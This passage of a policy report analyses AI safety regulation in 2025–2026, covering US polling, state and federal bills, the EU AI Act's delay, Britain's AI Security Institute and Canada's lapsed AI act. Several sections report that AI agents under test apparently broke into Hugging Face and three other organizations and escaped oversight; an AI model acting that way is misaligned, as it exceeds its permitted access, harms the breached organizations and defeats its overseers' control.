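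Casper and colleagues base much of their argument on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, since those rules produce the missing information at fairly low cost. They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In early 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government institute to study AI.

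Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence." They point out that five of the 17 researchers had business ties that their article did not disclose. The comparison shows that a demand for evidence can serve as an excuse, but not whether the demand is mistaken for AI, because the dangers of tobacco and climate change proved real. A fair test would also include warnings that turned out to be wrong.

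The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. The 17 researchers also recommended incident reporting but did not say how regulators should obtain reports, so the main disagreement is whether reporting should be compulsory. California moved toward Casper and colleagues' position when it dropped SB 1047's ban on risky releases, a substantive rule, and passed SB 53, which mostly requires plans and reports.

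Companies still have a reason to oppose process rules, because the information these rules produce could lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer to a voter, but it would hardly reassure a company that expects the evidence to be damaging.

### What the public learned in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was a warning about what a model could do, and no accident had occurred.

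On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that agents it was testing had probably done it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April. Meta and Google later acknowledged breaches too.

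These events only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and revealed the possibility of worse harm, but they injured nobody, and the public often learned of them after the companies had. Everyone learns of a hurricane at once, but an AI developer can often choose when to announce an incident and may wait until Congress is in recess.

The burst of disclosures also makes it hard to tell whether the danger was growing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of known incidents can rise because systems become more dangerous, people use them more, or journalists and companies report more of the incidents that occur. At least some of the increase in July came from reporting, since Anthropic's breaches had begun months earlier.

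Self-driving cars are an exception because researchers can calculate their number of crashes per mile. California makes companies that test them on public roads report collisions, and records how many miles the cars drive. The news-based database that Abraham and colleagues used contained only 75 self-driving incidents in more than ten years, and reports appeared an average of 170 days late. To calculate a similar rate for AI agents, researchers would need to know how many tests companies run and how many go wrong.

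### How much public opinion changed

Most Americans were worried about AI before the summer. In August 2025, 67% expected it to have consequences people could not control, and 68% wanted the government to regulate it for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In January 2026, 6 in 10 registered voters told Fox News that AI use was moving too quickly. In May, 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

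Polls after the disclosures found similar results. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in an AP-NORC survey released in October thought AI was developing too fast. The January poll surveyed registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development, so the small difference between the two results is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

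Polls that repeat the same question are more reliable, and the clearest increase in concern came too early for the incidents to explain it. By March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% of respondents in September thought AI had a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With September's sample of 1,277, that 3-point change is within sampling error. The August poll was also taken after the first disclosures, so the comparison misses any immediate reaction to them.

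In the September poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. By then, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The poll cannot separate the effect of these warnings from that of the break-ins.

Poll results on the most extreme AI dangers depend on how the question is worded. In May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In early March 2026, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. The lower figure does not mean people had become less worried, since AI could threaten civilization without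 taking control of humans.

The priority people give AI compared with other issues seems to have changed more than their support for regulating it. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks people which issues Trump and Congress should prioritize, and the share choosing AI rose from 7% to 21%, which is too large an increase to be sampling error. Support for regulation was already high and had limited room to grow, but many people who wanted it had not considered it a priority.

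People can choose several issues, so the 21% is not the share who thought AI was the most important one. AI had become a substantial but secondary issue. Navigator Research's *Perceptions And Concerns About Trump’s War Against Iran* reports that 58% chose inflation and the cost of living. Its *2025 Wrapped* reports that 44% chose jobs and the economy and 27% chose immigration in late 2025.

AI still ranked well behind other concerns in polls that asked for a single top issue. In late July, the Marquette Law School Poll found that 35% of the public named inflation and the cost of living and 15% named the national economy. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a survey from July 19 and 20, the four leading issues were threats to democracy, the economy, immigration and health care. The Emerson survey took place only days after Hugging Face's disclosure, when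 most voters had probably heard little about it.

Congressional staff also expected AI to matter little to voters. In April, only 6% of the senior staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) placed AI and data centers among voters' three most important issues. The November exit poll suggests they underestimated the issue.

### Safety, jobs and household bills

People who tell pollsters that AI should be a priority may be thinking of privacy or jobs rather than safety. In April 2026, 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. In June, before the break-ins, half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers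 Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) concludes that many voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, and finds that 79% worry that the government has no plan for industries that AI displaces. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) finds that by early October, half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. A larger share, 74%, were very concerned about gas and energy prices, up from 43% in January, before the conflict with Iran.

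People say AI safety matters to them when pollsters ask about it directly. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A politician could respond to the concern about workers with job training and leave the rules on testing unchanged.

Neither party seems to have gained an advantage on AI from the incidents. In a survey that ended four days before Hugging Face's disclosure, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 24% on the environment. In the autumn, few people in the AP-NORC survey thought either party had an advantage on AI.

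### Which came first, the incidents or the rules

The main American measures do not line up neatly with the incidents.

| Period | What the public learned | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | No comparable incident | The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws, 99 to 1; the governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| April to June 2026 | Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities | Illinois's legislature passed SB 315; Trump signed the order on voluntary testing; Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft |
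| July 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches | Illinois's governor signed SB 315; Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act |
| August and September 2026 | More detail on the July attack; AI companies' calls for a slowdown | California's governor signed two laws on voluntary outside checks; Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord |
| October 2026 | The incomplete visa applications | The White House demanded incident reports; three agencies issued voluntary guidance |

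California and New York acted without a major incident. Legislators in both states kept returning with new versions of a bill, and California also had a report from experts the governor had chosen. In Kingdon's terms, a good proposal and favorable politics were enough. Illinois voted after the Mythos announcement, which may have helped its bill pass, but the bill largely copied California's law.

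Mythos probably had more influence on the federal government. Trump's June order focused on cyber capabilities, the danger that the model had brought to attention. A frightening demonstration can therefore lead to action before anyone is hurt, at least when the action is voluntary and acceptable to the industry.

The FRONTIER Act's main ideas were published in June, so the July attack did not inspire the bill. The attack did strengthen the argument for it, and one co-sponsor cited the escape of an AI system to explain why incidents should not remain secret. The attack may also have influenced Trahan's later plan to expand incident reporting, though by then her party had won both chambers.

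The incidents most clearly affected the weakest kinds of rule, such as the agencies' October guidance. Officials can publish guidance while people are still paying attention, but passing a statute requires hearings, negotiations and votes.

It is too early to conclude that the incidents failed to produce a law. The Straits Times reported in September that the House would be in recess until November, and most state legislatures had finished their sessions before the Hugging Face attack in July. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and 17 months after the Hugging Face attack would be December 2027. The state sessions that begin in January will be a better test, especially if legislators try to widen the definition of an incident.

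There is less evidence on whether the rules last. No state has repealed its frontier AI law since July, but the laws in New York and Illinois have yet to take effect, and few legislatures have had a chance to vote. Recent incidents probably make an open repeal embarrassing, but they do less to prevent a quiet budget cut or a decision not to enforce the law.

### One incident, several remedies

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that people compete to explain the cause of a harm because the explanation determines who has to fix it. If the July attack happened because a company set up a test badly, better test environments might be enough. If it happened because companies train agents to pursue goals too aggressively, lawmakers have a reason to regulate training.

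Mythos can also be used to justify conflicting remedies, because a model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them or criminals exploit them. Officials can cite the same test result to argue for giving defenders early access or for keeping the model away from nearly everyone. In June 2026 the administration took some steps in each direction.

Lau and colleagues report that after the election, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, proposed mandatory incident reporting, a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and rules on liability. Mandatory reporting would give the government more information, on the assumption that it would then act. The power to halt deployment is meant for cases where the government already knows enough but cannot intervene. Liability rules leave more of the judgment to courts and make companies pay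 for the harm they cause.

Incidents strengthen both sides of the argument over whether federal law should replace state AI laws. An attack on computers across the country looks like a federal problem, but removing the states' reporting laws after such an attack would look reckless.

People also disagree about slowing AI development. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Trump objects that slowing down would help China. Even people who reject that objection may disagree about whether a slowdown means a few more weeks of testing or a pause lasting years.

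Both Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon have called for federal action. An alliance that broad could help a bill get 60 votes in the Senate, but its members might agree only that something must be done. A bill that includes something for each of them would resemble the laws that, according to Maltzman and Shipan, later Congresses were most likely to amend.

### After the headlines

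AI safety incidents compete with other AI issues for Congress's attention. Congress can address chip exports in the annual defense bill. Democrats still plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but they will have to fit this in among investigations of data centers and surveillance.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects policy to move in bursts. He told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked, or some people get hurt." He called the pattern "punctuated equilibria," a term from evolutionary biology that the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied to American policy in 1993. In their account, a few officials and lobbyists control an issue for years, until public attention brings in new participants who can change the rules quickly.

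AI may stay in the news longer than Downs's theory predicts, because it affects jobs and electricity bills as well as safety. That might not help safety rules, since public concern could shift entirely to unemployment, and legislators could use the next burst of attention to address jobs instead. Further break-ins might renew interest in safety, or people might come to see them as routine, as they often do with data breaches.

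Regular reports can bring an issue back to public attention without another accident. SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to publish an anonymized annual summary of critical safety incidents starting in 2027. But the law defines these incidents so narrowly that the first summary could list few or none, and legislators who relied on it might conclude that there were few safety problems in 2026.

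## How the European Union, Britain and Canada compare

American lawmakers struggle to pass AI safety rules and keep them intact. The cause could be the two opposed parties, the number of institutions that can block or undo a decision, or the subject itself, since a few powerful companies bear most of the cost of frontier AI rules. Comparing the United States with the European Union, Britain and Canada is a rough test of these explanations because their politics work differently.

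The European Parliament has eight political groups, none of them close to a majority, and it has to agree on laws with the 27 national governments. In Britain, a party with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill. Canada has a similar system, but its governing party had no majority when it tried to pass an AI law. If AI rules face the same problems in all three places, the two-party system cannot be the whole explanation.

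### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately from AI systems built for a particular use. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a French bank built a loan-approval system on an American company's model, the AI Office would supervise the American developer and French authorities would supervise the bank's system. The AI Office also supervises products that developers build on their own models, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

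The EU's AI Act usually requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, though some open-source models are exempt from parts of this duty. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", whose developers must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

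Frontier developers have one main supervisor in Europe, the AI Office. It is part of the European Commission, which also proposes laws and promotes European industry, so the Commission's political leaders can influence how strictly the office enforces the AI Act.

The Act also generally stops member countries from adding their own requirements for the AI systems it covers, much as a federal ceiling would. Member countries keep some control over penalties. Italy, for example, introduced criminal penalties in September 2026 for failing to adopt required safeguards on high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. But a member country has little room to impose a duty that the EU has postponed, whereas California could act alone if Congress did nothing.

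### How the Omnibus postponed part of the Act

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and policing. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates.

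Large majorities in the European Parliament supported both the AI Act and its delay. Parliament passed the Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In March 2026, after a European election, it adopted its position on the delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Too few members voted no for any of the five largest political groups to have opposed it as a bloc. National governments had agreed on their own position earlier that month in the Council of the EU, where most laws need the votes of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population.

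Negotiators settled the remaining differences in May. The changes entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, lending and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
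| Ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those developers' duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

Supporters of the delay could fairly argue that companies cannot comply with a duty before anyone has explained what it requires. But the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Because of the delay, a hiring system sold in 2027 may never have to meet those duties.

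The same package also tightened the law where the harm was easy to see, by banning non-consensual AI-generated nudes. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's Grok chatbot produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Minnesota's legislature passed its own ban almost unanimously, so this part of AI policy attracts broad support on both sides of the Atlantic.

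### The first months of European enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could owe €600 million, while New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

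The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mondaq dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. News reports put the number of recipients at more than 30, but according to Mondaq, those were companies that had failed to publish summaries of their training data. The safety inquiry was a smaller, separate set of requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not name the companies that received it.

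The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Such a request comes before any formal proceeding and does not mean that a company broke the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If a court disagreed with her, Europe would have much larger fines than California but a similar gap in coverage.

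The AI Office may also have too few staff to use its powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself. Until they are ready, it has to rely more on what developers choose to show it.

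Critics worry that strict rules will keep new models out of Europe. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Smith attributes this to regulation. But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act probably explains at most part of the EU's 11%. Privacy law and companies' commercial priorities could explain much of the rest.

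### Britain's institute without a law

Britain's AI Security Institute is an office inside a government department. No act of Parliament created it, so ministers could close it without a vote. But Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, although Rishi Sunak's Conservatives had founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour gave it its current name in February 2025 and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias or freedom of speech. Andy Burnham also kept it after replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026.

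Neither British party had promised to close the institute, and both have found it useful in diplomacy. Sunak launched it around an international AI safety summit, and Burnham is offering its expertise to other countries as Britain prepares to lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The institute also has over a hundred technical experts, according to a speech by the AI minister (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). These experts would be hard to replace if a government closed the institute.

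But the institute has no legal right to see a model, so it depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although American organizations had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its testing before a release. The institute's director told Parliament that nobody outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

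Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration reversed its position in October, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute then resumed testing unreleased models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

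The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that the institute's independence is limited. The White House can ask American companies to stop giving British testers access to their models, even though it cannot order the testers to stop. A British law requiring access would help only if developers chose to obey it rather than leave the British market.

### Why the promised British bill has not appeared

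Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year, and by convention it does not block a government's manifesto promises. By December 2026 the government had still not introduced an AI bill, even though it would have faced no obstacle like the US Senate's 60-vote rule or a presidential veto.

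Several explanations for the delay are plausible. Press reports in early 2025 attributed it partly to the government's wish to stay close to the new Trump administration. Disputes over AI and copyright then dominated the final stages of a separate data bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Those disputes gave ministers a reason to avoid another AI bill. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government has also struggled to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

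Members of Parliament want faster progress. A committee of both chambers called for comprehensive AI legislation in September. The Commons business committee later asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks, pause risky training and block a model's release. Its report lists ten gaps in British law, including no power to obtain access to models and no duty to report incidents and near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Alex Sobel, a Labour member, has introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it lacks government support and such bills rarely pass.

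The British government has so far preferred to extend an existing bill. In October it added an AI clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services such as energy. Smith describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and punish those that refuse, and objects that Parliament had hardly any time to examine it. Miller, who heads a company that monitors AI agents, describes a much narrower clause in his article *Cyber security*. He notes that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies would still report near misses voluntarily. When a member of the Commons asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Twelve regulators share enforcement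 of the existing rules, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, so Britain could have some of the same coordination problems as Washington.

According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, AI seemed a peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office, but a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department and a warning letter from the institute changed that. On November 30 he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks.

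Burnham wants common international principles before a British AI law, and aims to agree on them at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a good argument for this order, since Britain depends on foreign models and a catastrophe could start anywhere. But the United States belongs to the G20, and Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme." If Britain waits for his agreement, he can delay a British law as effectively as he could veto an American one. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to adopt some safeguards before the summit.

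### How Canada's bill lapsed

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. The bill would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offenses. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations and put enforcement under the industry minister, whose department promotes the businesses the bill would have regulated.

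The government placed the act inside a larger bill, C-27, that would also have rewritten Canada's privacy law, which tied the AI rules to disputes over privacy as well. In late 2023 the minister proposed extensive amendments to the act, including duties for general-purpose systems. A House of Commons committee then spent much of 2024 on the bill's privacy sections.

Justin Trudeau's Liberals had no majority, and a Conservative protest over unrelated government documents blocked most business in the House from September 2024. On January 6, 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and cancelled all unfinished government bills. The AI act lapsed after two and a half years without a final vote.

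The Liberals won the next election under Mark Carney, so the bill's sponsors stayed in power, but they did not simply reintroduce it. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in 2025 that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic growth. That left Canada with weaker measures it had adopted while the bill was pending, including a 2023 voluntary code for developers of generative AI and an AI safety institute founded in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

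American bills face a similar deadline. Any that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Canada's experience suggests that supporters may decide against reintroducing a bill even if they keep their seats.

### Durability in the three cases

The EU's two sets of rules need separate rows because the Omnibus treated them so differently.

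| Case | In force | Original content | Money and staff | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Kept | A small evaluation unit | Information requests since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Not until December 2027 at the earliest | Largely kept, but postponed | Depends on each country's authorities | None yet |
| UK AI Security Institute | Since 2023 | Still tests models, with a narrower focus | Well funded | No power to compel companies |
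| Canada's AI act | Never | Lapsed with the bill | None | None |

The European case is the clearest evidence that politicians can retreat from an AI rule without party conflict. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed the delay, and large majorities supported both measures. As in Colorado, no opposing party had taken power before the retreat.

Europe and Colorado also both postponed duties that had not yet started. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when the Omnibus took effect, and they survived. This supports the theory of policy feedback, since companies that have already paid to comply have less to gain from a delay. Another possible explanation is that the high-risk rules cover thousands of European businesses, while the rules for the most advanced models mostly affect a few American companies with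 less influence over European governments. If the policy feedback explanation is right, New York's and Illinois's laws should be safer once they take effect in January 2027, while the Illinois audits will remain exposed until 2028.

The British government could have passed an AI bill with its own votes and chose not to, which weakens the idea that divided institutions are the main obstacle to a law. Fear of losing access to advanced models, or of offending Washington, can stop a bill before any legislature votes on it. Britain also shows that an office without a statute can last if no party wants to close it. This supports the argument that polarization matters most for rules and offices with a weak legal basis, and suggests that the lack of a statute is not the only cause of CAISI's troubles.

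The Canadian case offers more support for divided authority as a cause. A majority government could probably have passed the bill before 2025. But the conflict that stopped it was over other issues, and the Liberals' later loss of interest suggests that a lack of votes was not the only problem.

These comparisons are weak evidence about causes. If party conflict, divided institutions and industry influence can each be present or absent, there are eight possible combinations, and the four cases, including the United States, can cover at most half of them. The outcomes also differ in kind, since one is a law, one is a testing office and one is a failed bill. The cases are not independent either. British ministers adjusted their plans to suit Washington, the EU is regulating American companies, and all of these governments hear similar warnings about falling behind. American politics may therefore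 partly explain why several countries seem to face the same difficulty.
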